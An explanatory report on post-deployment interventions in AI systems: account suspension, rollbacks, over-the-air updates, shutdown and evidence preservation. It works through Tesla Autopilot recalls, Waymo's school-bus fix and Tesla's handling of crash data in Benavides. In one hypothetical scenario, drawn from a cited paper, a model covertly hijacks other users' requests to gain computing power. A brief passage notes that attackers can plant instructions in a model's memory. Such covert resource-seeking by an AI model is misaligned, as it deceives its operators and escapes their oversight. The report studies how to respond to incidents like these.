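# When developers may patch, disable or inspect deployed AI after an incident

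## What a developer can still do to an AI system after release

Developers often keep a connection to their AI systems after release, which lets them send new software, change the instructions a model runs on, close an account, switch a product off, or read what people typed into it. They do some of this every day, and they do it in a hurry after a crash, a harmful answer or a report of misuse. No single set of rules determines when they may take these steps.

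A hypothetical case shows how a quick fix can create other problems. A pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on a model it rents from a developer. At nine one morning, the assistant tells a customer to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she ends up in hospital. The pharmacy calls the developer. By ten, an engineer has found a badly worded instruction, replaced it and sent the new version to every branch. The next customer who asks gets the right answer. But the update overwrote the old instruction and cleared the morning's sessions, so a month later nobody can show the woman's family why the assistant answered as it did. The developer also made the change without asking the pharmacy, whose staff noticed the new version when the assistant began refusing questions it used to answer.

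The next customer needs the harm to stop. The injured woman and anyone who wants to prevent a repeat need evidence of what went wrong. The pharmacy relies on the assistant for its daily work and has some claim to be asked, or at least told, before an outsider changes it. Every real case also involves these three interests: stopping further harm, keeping the evidence, and respecting the people who own or rely on the system. A fast fix can serve one of them while harming the other two.

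Here, a remote intervention means any change, shutdown, restriction or inspection of a deployed system that the developer carries out from a distance. An incident is an event in which a deployed system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which someone discovers misuse or tampering. The developer makes the system, the deployer runs it for a purpose, and the user owns or uses it, though one party can have several of these roles. A log records a system's inputs, outputs and actions over time. A snapshot is a copy of the system's state or data at one moment, kept for later examination. Corrective action is any step that removes a risk, whether by repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall.

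### From one account to the whole system

*Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers most of the available interventions. The narrowest is to suspend one account. If someone is using a chatbot to plan a fraud, suspension cuts that person off without affecting other users. The suspended user can lose saved work, past conversations and a paid service at once, and has little leverage as an individual disputing the decision with a company.

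Suspension preserves existing evidence as long as closing the account does not also delete its history. It can still prevent investigators from collecting more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that defenders sometimes do better to let an attacker continue unaware, so that they can learn who he is and what he wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more cautious in its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. The guide accepts moving the attacker into a sealed-off environment for observation, but warns that an organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker goes on to hit others.

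A developer can also restrict one function for everybody, such as web browsing or a model's ability to operate other software. This closes one route to harm and keeps the rest of the product working. The underlying model doesn't change, so most of the evidence is preserved, though investigators will need a copy with the function still on to reproduce the failure. Even a seemingly mild limit can disrupt users. For example, shortening a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) breaks any application whose prompts exceed the new maximum.

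A developer can change a system's instructions or filters within minutes. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to steer the model, and a filter blocks certain inputs or outputs. Users may notice only that the system now declines some requests or answers differently. This is probably the easiest intervention to make without leaving a trace, because it can consist of replacing one piece of text with another. The system prompt can also be the cause of the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a modification of the system prompt, and an investigator who had only the corrected prompt would have found nothing wrong with it.

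A rollback replaces the current version of a model or program with an earlier one. It protects everyone using the faulty version if the earlier one doesn't have the same fault, but the developer may not know this in the first hours. Users lose whatever the newer version did better and any work they had adapted to it. If the developer deletes the withdrawn version, nobody can test it again.

Sending new software to every copy carries a different risk, since the replacement has no history of use. When the copies run in machines, the developer sends the software over each machine's network connection, which is called an over-the-air update. One update can erase the failed version from an entire fleet, including the machine that crashed. Owners then have a product that behaves differently from the one they bought. The law sometimes treats the update as a recall, which is a legally defined correction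 of a safety defect, with notice to a regulator and to owners, whether or not the product is physically returned.

Shutdown is the broadest measure, and it can stop a harm that nobody yet understands. How much disruption it causes depends on how many people rely on the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had significant dependants by then. They expect later shutdowns to be harder and, in some industries, to lead to deaths. A shutdown can also destroy evidence. *Incident Response*, a Portland State University course page, describes destroying evidence to stop the damage as the most common mistake in the field. Powering off a computer wipes its working memory, which holds the running processes, the state of network connections and the encryption keys.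 Disconnecting the machine from the network contains the problem and leaves the memory readable.

Developers can also inspect a deployed system without changing it. Reading logs and conversations is often the only way to find out what happened, but it exposes people who may have done nothing wrong and who have told the system about their illnesses, debts and quarrels. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain material for investigators, including activity logs. They also regret that public incident reports leave out sensitive details, namely an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. Keeping fewer records would protect users, but Microsoft warns in its guidance on incident response for AI that privacy-protective defaults narrow the forensic record. A company that stores almost nothing may be unable to explain what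 happened when a user is hurt.

### Copy first, then change

Much of the evidence lost in these examples could have been saved by doing the steps in a different order. NIST recommends taking a snapshot of a system as soon as responders suspect an incident, before they alter the system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document, applies this to AI. It recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights (the trained numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and of any database it draws on.

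A language model will generally not produce exactly the same output twice, even from identical input, so an investigator who reruns a saved copy of the old version may never see the failure. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants responders to preserve the raw outputs, along with the system prompt, the user's prompt and the other settings in force. To be usable, a log must also include the model version and any outside tools the model called.

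The same framework lists purging conversation history among the containment steps for models with memory. Purging makes sense because an attacker can plant instructions in the memory that keep working until someone removes them. But those instructions are also evidence of the attack. Copying the history before purging it removes the hazard and keeps the evidence, while a responder following a checklist that puts the purge first would destroy the evidence.

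Guidance differs on whether to contain the harm or preserve evidence first. Microsoft counts "containment before investigation" among the fundamentals that carry over from older practice. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal published for criticism, gives first priority to preserving evidence, before a preferred explanation can "harden into the official account". Developers can often do both, because they can copy evidence without stopping to investigate it. The engineer in the pharmacy case could have saved the old instruction in seconds and still sent the fix by ten. The two priorities conflict only when copying takes time and people are getting hurt meanwhile. In that case, it seems right to stop the harm first and record what evidence was lost as a result. NIST lists the need to preserve evidence as one criterion for choosing a containment strategy,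 alongside potential damage and service availability, and remarks that most malware incidents do not merit collecting evidence at all.

The law can limit what a developer may do to an AI system after release. A preservation duty prohibits destroying or altering material that may be evidence. The EU's AI Act also restricts certain changes to a system after a serious incident until the provider has informed the authorities.

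### Where the system runs

All of this assumes that the developer can reach the system. It can reach a hosted model, which runs on servers it controls, and every user gets each change at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers that come with hosting, including monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The deployer can also act. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a division of labour in which the provider might roll back the model or revoke access to it, while the deployer disables the application or cuts a compromised connection. The pharmacy could have taken its assistant offline at five past nine without altering the developer's evidence.

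A connected machine such as a car has its own copy of the software. The developer can send an update, but the machine has to be online to receive it and the owner may have to accept the installation, so different machines can run different versions for weeks. Part of the record of an incident may exist only in the machine, which the developer does not own.

When a copy of the system runs inside a customer's network, the developer may have no connection to it, as in some military deployments, and then has to rely on the customer's cooperation. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to require in advance, by contract, that any partner holding the weights carry out the developer's corrections.

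A developer that releases an open-weight model permanently gives up its connection to the copies people run, since anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that once the company had released those two models, it could neither add protections against a determined attacker nor revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that downloaded copies cannot be rolled back wholesale. The developer can still publish a better version and hope that people adopt it.

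The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and deployers as the main remaining points of control after an open-weight model is released. It also describes ways to trace a modified copy back to its original, such as watermarks in the weights. Cloud companies can switch off copies that run on their machines. The developer's loss of control also has benefits, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from the people who depend on it, and the version that failed stays available for testing. But logs exist only if whoever ran the copy kept them.

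Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), sorts systems by how far operators can see what a system is doing and why (observability) and how far they can contain it (controllability). Operators who can contain a system but not observe it cannot identify the cause of an incident, so they overreact and may suspend the whole system over a fault in one part. Good logs therefore help investigators and also protect users from needless shutdowns, a benefit that people who oppose logging on privacy grounds have to weigh.

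### The framework of 2023

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, most work on dangerous AI concerned testing before release. They argued that testing would miss some problems, and that users would find ways to make a released model more capable than its developer had expected. They describe five measures a developer can take after release: restricting particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, restricting capabilities or features, restricting uses, and shutting the model down. Developers can combine these measures. For example, a company might keep emergency services connected while reducing everyone else's access.

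They arrange the work in four stages, which they adapted from NIST's guide:

- In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who has authority to act, and agrees fallback systems with customers whose safety depends on the model.
- Monitoring and analysis means watching for those thresholds and separating real incidents from false alarms.
- In execution, the developer alerts authorities and partners, contains the harm, and starts on the underlying fault.
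- Recovery and follow-up covers the repair, tests before any return to service, notice and possibly refunds to customers, and a review of root causes.

The paper's account of how to act fast without cutting off a hospital still holds up well. It covers only models behind an interface that the developer or another upstream party controls, and says the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

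The framework gives little guidance on evidence. It provides for monitoring logs and root cause analysis, and an appendix mentions forensic work to trace an incident to whoever hosted the model. It contains no step for preserving the failed system before changing it, which is strange because NIST's guide has a section on this. The toolkit includes "decommissioning", which can mean destroying the model's data, with no instruction to keep a copy. One of the paper's scenarios shows why a copy matters. A model begins returning answers unrelated to users' questions, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. Staff study the strange answers those customers still receive, suspect a hack and shut the model down. Only later tests, which could not be run if the model had been destroyed, reveal that the model itself had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing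 power.

The paper recommends that developers use contracts and public communication to establish corrections as "allowable actions", and that they notify customers when they act, starting with safety-critical ones. It suggests encryption to limit how much monitoring intrudes on privacy. It allows developers to block people for anticipated misuse but describes no appeal, and users have no say in a correction beyond having accepted the terms. Giving users so little say is defensible for the catastrophes the paper focuses on, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, because nobody should be able to veto stopping one. It is much harder to defend for smaller and far more common incidents, such as a chatbot flattering people or a car braking late.

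Later guidance has addressed the gap on evidence more than the gap on consent. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities for taking a model offline has columns for the incident commander, engineers, lawyers and communications staff, but none for customers. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed response playbooks as something organisations "could develop".

Outsiders can check little of what developers do. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases and sorted the reported responses. Restrictions and rollbacks were common enough to need their own category. But the entries are based on news articles, and the researchers stress that engineering fixes and retraining mostly stay in internal records. They also did not verify that the reported responses took place.

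Judging an intervention requires answering several questions. Was harm still continuing when the developer acted, or had the danger passed, leaving time to copy the system and consult others? What record of the failed system survived, and who besides the developer could examine it? Who could refuse the change, and how would refusing have disadvantaged them or put others at risk? Whom did the developer tell, and was that before or after it acted? Could users recover an account or function removed by mistake, and could investigators run the old version again?

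## A software patch or a recall: Tesla's Autopilot, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021 Tesla sent some of its cars an over-the-air update that helped Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. A car that detected the lights would alert its driver and adjust its speed. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines cruise control, which holds the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time.

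The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had already opened an investigation on 13 August into eleven incidents involving stationary first-responder vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged, according to AutoInformed, a car industry news site. On 31 August it sent Tesla questions about them. By October, some cars on the road no longer ran the software that NHTSA was investigating, and Tesla had not filed a recall for the change.

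In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. This applies even if the manufacturer sends an over-the-air update to mitigate the defect, as long as the defect poses an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA did not object to Tesla's update itself, which might well protect police officers at the roadside.

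Most updates fall outside that rule, because most don't mitigate a defect of that kind, and NHTSA did not assert that this one did. It asked Tesla for the facts that would settle the matter:

- Which internal investigations and incidents on the road had led to the update?
- Which models had received it, why those, and why could some cars not accept it?
- For each crash already under investigation, would the update have changed the timing or the outcome?
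- Did Tesla intend to file a recall, and if not, on what technical or legal basis?

The question about past crashes was difficult for Tesla because saying that the update would have prevented them came close to conceding a defect, while saying that it would have changed nothing raised doubts about the update's purpose. An honest answer also required a good record of how the old software behaved before each collision. Tesla held much of that record, as a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida later showed.

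### What a recall notice adds to a patch

A declared patch and an undeclared one can be identical to the driver, since the same code arrives over the same connection, but the declaration gives other people information about the defect. The manufacturer must describe the defect and the danger it poses, count the affected vehicles, give a dated history of what it learned and decided, and explain how the new software differs from the old. It also writes to the owners, who then know that the new software fixes a safety fault, and reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy. NHTSA publishes these reports, so a crash victim's lawyer or a rival engineer can read them.

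The statement of the defect is probably the most useful part of a recall, because people can later test the fix against it. NHTSA can open a recall query, which investigates whether a remedy adequately addressed the defect the manufacturer declared. Without a declaration, the agency first has to work out what the manufacturer was trying to repair and which vehicles received the repair.

In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance product, over crashes in which visibility was poor for the cameras and the system either failed to detect this or warned the driver too late. Tesla had an update to the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA (2026) planned to find out which vehicles were getting the update and which were compatible with it, whereas a recall filing gives a vehicle count at the outset. The agency had asked Tesla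 much the same about the emergency-light update in October 2021.

### Recall 23V838

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an Autopilot investigation that ran for more than two years. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency had to set aside about half of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not involved. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Another 145 happened on slippery roads. In 111, the driver accidentally overrode the steering, which cancelled Autosteer.

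NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much Autopilot let them do. It called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do.

The agency began a series of meetings with Tesla about its concerns on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December. The declared defect was that the "prominence and scope" of Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla's notice to owners, describes the recall as voluntary. It was voluntary in that nobody had ordered it, though it came 28 months after the investigation opened.

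A rollback would have been no help here. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, which is Tesla's own filing, the defect covered every version of Autosteer before the one with the remedy. The company had to build something new, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, steering by accident cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that he has to take over.
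- Off the highway, the system became stricter about the driver's attention as the car approached traffic lights and other controls.
- It monitored the driver more closely in the moments after he engaged Autopilot.
- Drivers who ignored the warnings often enough lost Autopilot for a week. The threshold was three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. (Tesla has other ways of taking self-driving functions away from owners, including outright bans.)
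- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warnings became larger and moved up the screen, nearer to the driver's line of sight.

Tesla delivered all this very quickly by car industry standards. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, and letters to owners began going out on 10 February 2024. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 cars, nearly 90 percent, had been remedied as of the 1 May 2024 report. The count rose to 1,917,593 by late July 2024 and 2,007,492, about 98.8 percent, by January 2026. Recalls that send owners to a workshop usually have much lower completion rates.

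That left 23,728 cars, some of which have probably left the road. Tesla reported none of its recalled vehicles as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe when the oldest date from 2012.

### Installed but not necessarily fixed

A completion figure shows how many cars have received the software, but not whether those cars crash less. In April 2024, before the first completion report was in, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened recall query RQ24009 to examine whether the remedy worked. It gave its reasons in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and in its 6 May information request to Tesla.

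NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, including all three kinds of crash from the original investigation. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. In six, the car went out of control on a slippery surface. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering and left the cruise control running.

A recall remedy can be worth having without preventing every crash, and these 20 crashes, across well over a million cars, don't show whether Autopilot's safety record got better or worse. Judging that requires knowing how far the cars drove on Autopilot with and without the remedy. Tesla had those figures, and NHTSA asked for them broken down by week.

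The agency's own tests are more informative. Its engineers covered the cabin camera, compared the warnings before and after the remedy, and could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. The work was preliminary and tested only one condition, but it compared the old software directly with the new. That comparison gets harder to make as the update replaces the old version across the fleet.

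Tesla also changed the remedy after the recall, adjusting the sensitivity and sampling window of the closer monitoring that follows engagement. It may have had sound engineering reasons, such as too many false alarms. But a car that received both the December 2023 software and a later revision appears only once in the completion count, so outsiders cannot tell from the count which version of the fix it is running. NHTSA said it would evaluate this and any other changes to the remedy, and the reasons for them.

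Tesla had also left some updates out of the recall. One aimed to reduce crashes in which cars hydroplane, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised the underlying problems with Tesla before the recall. The agency now asked why Tesla had kept these updates separate, how many crashes it had expected them to prevent, how many they had prevented, and whether it would file a recall for them. This repeated the dispute of October 2021, except that Tesla had since declared one defect and was patching what looked like related defects without declaring them.

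NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome for RQ24009, and it is unclear whether the query is still active more than two and a half years after the agency opened it. The January 2026 completion report does not establish whether the remedy was adequate.

### May an owner undo a safety fix?

The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the recall over the air. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and could turn it off just as easily. NHTSA's testers could change it while driving.

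This setting was part of the recall and addressed a danger in the older double pull, where the first pull starts the cruise control and the second adds Autosteer. If the driver then nudges the wheel hard enough, Autosteer cancels but the cruise control keeps going, and the driver may believe that the car is still steering itself. Five of the 20 crashes after the remedy were of this type, but it isn't public whether those five cars had the new setting on. A car counts as remedied even with the setting off, and NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars in the whole fleet had it on.

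There is a reasonable case for letting owners decline a correction. They bought a car with one set of controls, and changing those overnight can confuse a driver who reaches for the stalk out of habit. In a statement that appears in EV InFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, Tesla argued more broadly that its customers are "far safer" when they can decide when to engage Autopilot. It cited one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use in the last quarter of 2022, against one per 1.4 million for its drivers without it. Those figures are weak evidence, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway. They are also irrelevant to whether drivers should be able to decline a correction to Autopilot.

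The stronger argument against leaving the choice to owners is that other people can get hurt. A driver who keeps the double pull exposes his passengers, people in the next lane and paramedics at the roadside to a risk they didn't agree to. A setting meant to stop a car from driving on with nobody steering should at least be on by default, with a clear explanation on the screen. Tesla could then have let owners return to the old controls after reading the explanation while parked. This would have addressed the worry about habit, kept some choice and made the completion count more meaningful.

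Tesla required owners' consent for only one part of this recall. Owners could not refuse the stricter monitoring or the one-week suspensions separately from the rest of the update. Oddly, the optional part was the one that most directly addressed a known type of crash. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasoning.

### Patches that never became recalls

In other cases Tesla fixed problems without a recall and NHTSA accepted the result. In 2022 the agency opened an inquiry, covering about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, into unexpected braking with nothing in front of the car. Tesla released software updates early that year. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) lists 300 reports when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 by the time NHTSA closed it on 2 July.

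The fall in complaints is better evidence than a completion figure because it measures the problem rather than the delivery of the software, but it doesn't prove that the updates caused the fall. The 300 complaints had built up before the inquiry opened, so they aren't comparable with a single year's count. Owners may also tire of reporting a fault that is already in the news. Updates from early 2022 can't easily explain why complaints more than halved between 2024 and 2025, so later software or declining interest presumably contributed. Still, a fall to almost nothing is hard to attribute to declining interest alone. The agency also judged the hazard to be low, because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the following vehicle did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

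NHTSA added in its closing document that ending the inquiry did not rule out a defect, and it kept the right to act later. Owners therefore have no official answer on whether their cars had a safety defect.

Summon, a feature that lets an owner move the car from outside it, followed a similar course. In at least two crashes, the system failed to detect that snow had blocked the cameras before the car hit parked vehicles. Another car hit the arm of a parking garage gate. Tesla sent out six updates during the investigation in 2025 without waiting for a recall order, according to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case because incidents were rare and mild, with no major crash or air bag deployment.

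Both outcomes are consistent with the 2021 letter, which requires a notice only for defects that pose an unreasonable risk. They show that, in practice, the manufacturer first decides whether its own fault crosses that threshold, and NHTSA may review the decision years later. An early patch also keeps the crash count low, which then becomes the reason no recall was necessary. This rewards companies for acting quickly, which is good for other road users, but it also means the public learns least about the faults that companies handle fastest.

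Tesla doesn't always take this route. In early 2025 it declared a recall of roughly 376,000 cars that could lose power steering assistance, and fixed them with remote software, so it could evidently file the notice and still send a quick fix. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026.

### Waymo's school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers a clearer test of whether installing an update on every vehicle is enough. It owns its whole fleet, so no private owner can postpone the update or leave a setting off.

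NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus, then driven around it, past its extended stop arm and close to the children getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that other such incidents had likely occurred.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting correctly behind or opposite a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. A safety committee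 decided on 30 October to send a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the filing is dated 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected to the fault and no collisions.

This filing is far more informative than release notes, and outsiders could use it. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reported a complaint from the Austin school district in Texas that five violations had occurred after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. According to the filing, the fix had only begun to reach the cars that day, so some of the five violations may have involved cars still waiting for it. If the letter referred to the same fix, it was more reassuring than the facts supported.

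The violations continued after 17 November. By January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24 since the start of the school year, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one more on 25 March.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has published details of an incident on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus, then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student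 Passengers* (2026) is preliminary, but on this account the immediate cause differed from the one in the recall. The software patch could have worked as Waymo described and the car would still have passed the children. The buses carry their own cameras, so investigators had video that did not come from the developer, which is unusual.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. NHTSA could make that comparison because the recall filing contains the date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency marked the total number of incidents as confidential, and quotes Waymo's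 reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and later updates may have solved the problem, but the November 2025 fix was insufficient for months even though every affected car had it.

Because Waymo owns the cars, the law didn't require it to send letters to owners. Recall law also gives no right to notice to schoolchildren, their parents or the district, who had the most at stake. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined because it believed the fix was sufficient and that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The comparison has some basis, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But suspending service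 only at school pick-up and drop-off times would have protected children while Waymo found out whether the fix worked, at the cost of some fares. Given what happened over the winter, Waymo should have agreed to a suspension during those hours.

### Does the paperwork slow down the fix?

A manufacturer can object that filing takes time engineers could spend on the repair, and that the word "recall" makes a free update that installs overnight sound like the fix for a serious mechanical fault.

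These cases offer little support for the complaint about time. Waymo finished installing its fix 15 days before it decided to hold a recall. Tesla sent out the emergency-light update before it received the letter about paperwork. NHTSA's position in 2021 was that a notice must accompany a safety fix, but it did not ask Tesla to hold back updates until the agency had approved them. The long delay before recall 23V838 came from the investigation and the dispute over whether there was a defect, and Tesla was free to improve its driver monitoring at any point in those 28 months.

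A recall carries a stigma even when the fix is a software update. EV InFocus reported the Autopilot recall as the thirteenth to affect Tesla that year, without distinguishing software updates from faulty parts. Declaring a defect also gives lawyers a statement they can use on behalf of clients who crashed. A company that expects this might delay a useful patch, or avoid studying a problem closely enough to be said to know about it, since the five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company knows of the defect.

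Fear of the word "recall" doesn't seem to have stopped Tesla from sending fixes. It sent patches for emergency lights, braking, Summon, hydroplaning and turn lanes, several of them during an investigation. If the stigma had any effect, it was on how many of those fixes Tesla declared as recalls.

One remedy would be a simpler filing for updates that affect safety but may not correct a defect. The manufacturer would state what behaviour it changed, on which cars and on what date, and keep a copy of the replaced version, without conceding a defect. It already needs to know these details to send the update. Owners would not get a letter about every small adjustment, because they would soon stop reading them, and NHTSA could still insist on a full recall where the risk was unreasonable. Some companies would use the simpler filing to avoid a recall. Even then, the agency would start with a dated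 list of changes and would not have to ask which cars had received which updates, as it did in 2021 and again in 2026.

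## Crash records that only the company holds: Benavides v. Tesla and Cruise

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

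McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road. Whether Autopilot shared the blame depended on what the car had detected, how early, and what the software then did. Only the car's data could show this. Tesla received that data within minutes of the crash. Years later, it told the lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family that it didn't have the data, but it later admitted that it did.

### Where the data went

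After the collision, the car's computer combined video, readings from the car's internal network and other crash data into a package, which Tesla calls a snapshot. It compressed the package and sent it to Tesla wirelessly. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a chronology based on trial transcripts and openly hostile to the company, puts the upload within about three minutes of the crash.

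Tesla's system automatically confirmed that the snapshot had arrived, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file marks its storage space as free, but the data remains recoverable until the computer writes something else there. In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony that this was standard practice for Teslas after a collision.

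Nobody at Tesla therefore had to decide to remove the record from the wreck. The design makes sense for routine uploads, since a car has limited storage. But after a fatal crash, it leaves the manufacturer, a likely defendant, with the only easily readable copy. The file's name included the words "airbag-deployment", so the software had already identified this as a serious crash. Tesla could have programmed the car to keep such files.

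When a snapshot reaches Tesla, software unpacks it and spreads the contents across servers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), staff can look up a snapshot in an index by an identifier for either the car's Autopilot computer or the trip.

It is less clear what happened to this snapshot after it arrived. An engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the file "untouched", with logs showing when it had arrived. The court order states that Tesla had the data on its servers all along. Someone may have deleted one copy while the contents survived elsewhere, but these accounts don't establish whether that happened.

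### Five years of requests

The police were the first to ask Tesla for the crash records. In May 2019, Corporal David Riso, who was investigating the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. Riso testified that the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to write in it. He followed the wording exactly. Tesla sent him the owner's manual and infotainment data, including call logs, but not the snapshot, which it had received four weeks earlier.

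In June, at a meeting the lawyer had arranged, Riso took the wreck's central screen controller and its Autopilot computer, which had held the snapshot, to a Tesla service centre. The technician had never extracted data from an Autopilot computer. He returned a thumb drive, warned that its contents were corrupted, and later swore that he had never switched the Autopilot computer on. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

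Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that starting the computer sets off automatic processes, which can include a software update. Any of these processes could have overwritten the unlinked file.

Benavides's sister sued on behalf of the estate in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. Starting in May 2023, they asked Tesla for crash data and for an augmented video, which shows what the car's systems were detecting and planning. Tesla searched its servers and found forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but neither of the two identifiers. It concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot and told the court in May 2024 that it had no further log data.

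The plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they obtained both parts from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs and had spent years dismantling such computers, strongly opposed this. He told the Post that it was exactly what he would suggest if he wanted to destroy evidence. After the two sides eventually agreed on terms for access, specialists made a bit-for-bit copy of the memory chip, including files marked for deletion.

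In October 2024 the hacker opened the copy in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it in 2019.

He used it to make the augmented video that the jury later saw. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles an hour, those distances are just under two seconds and about 1.3 seconds from impact. The plaintiffs also said the logs showed that the radar had picked up the SUV when it was more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away. Moore testified that the map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, yet Autopilot neither disengaged nor warned the driver. Tesla maintains that McGee ignored alerts from the car that night.

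### A failed search or a cover-up?

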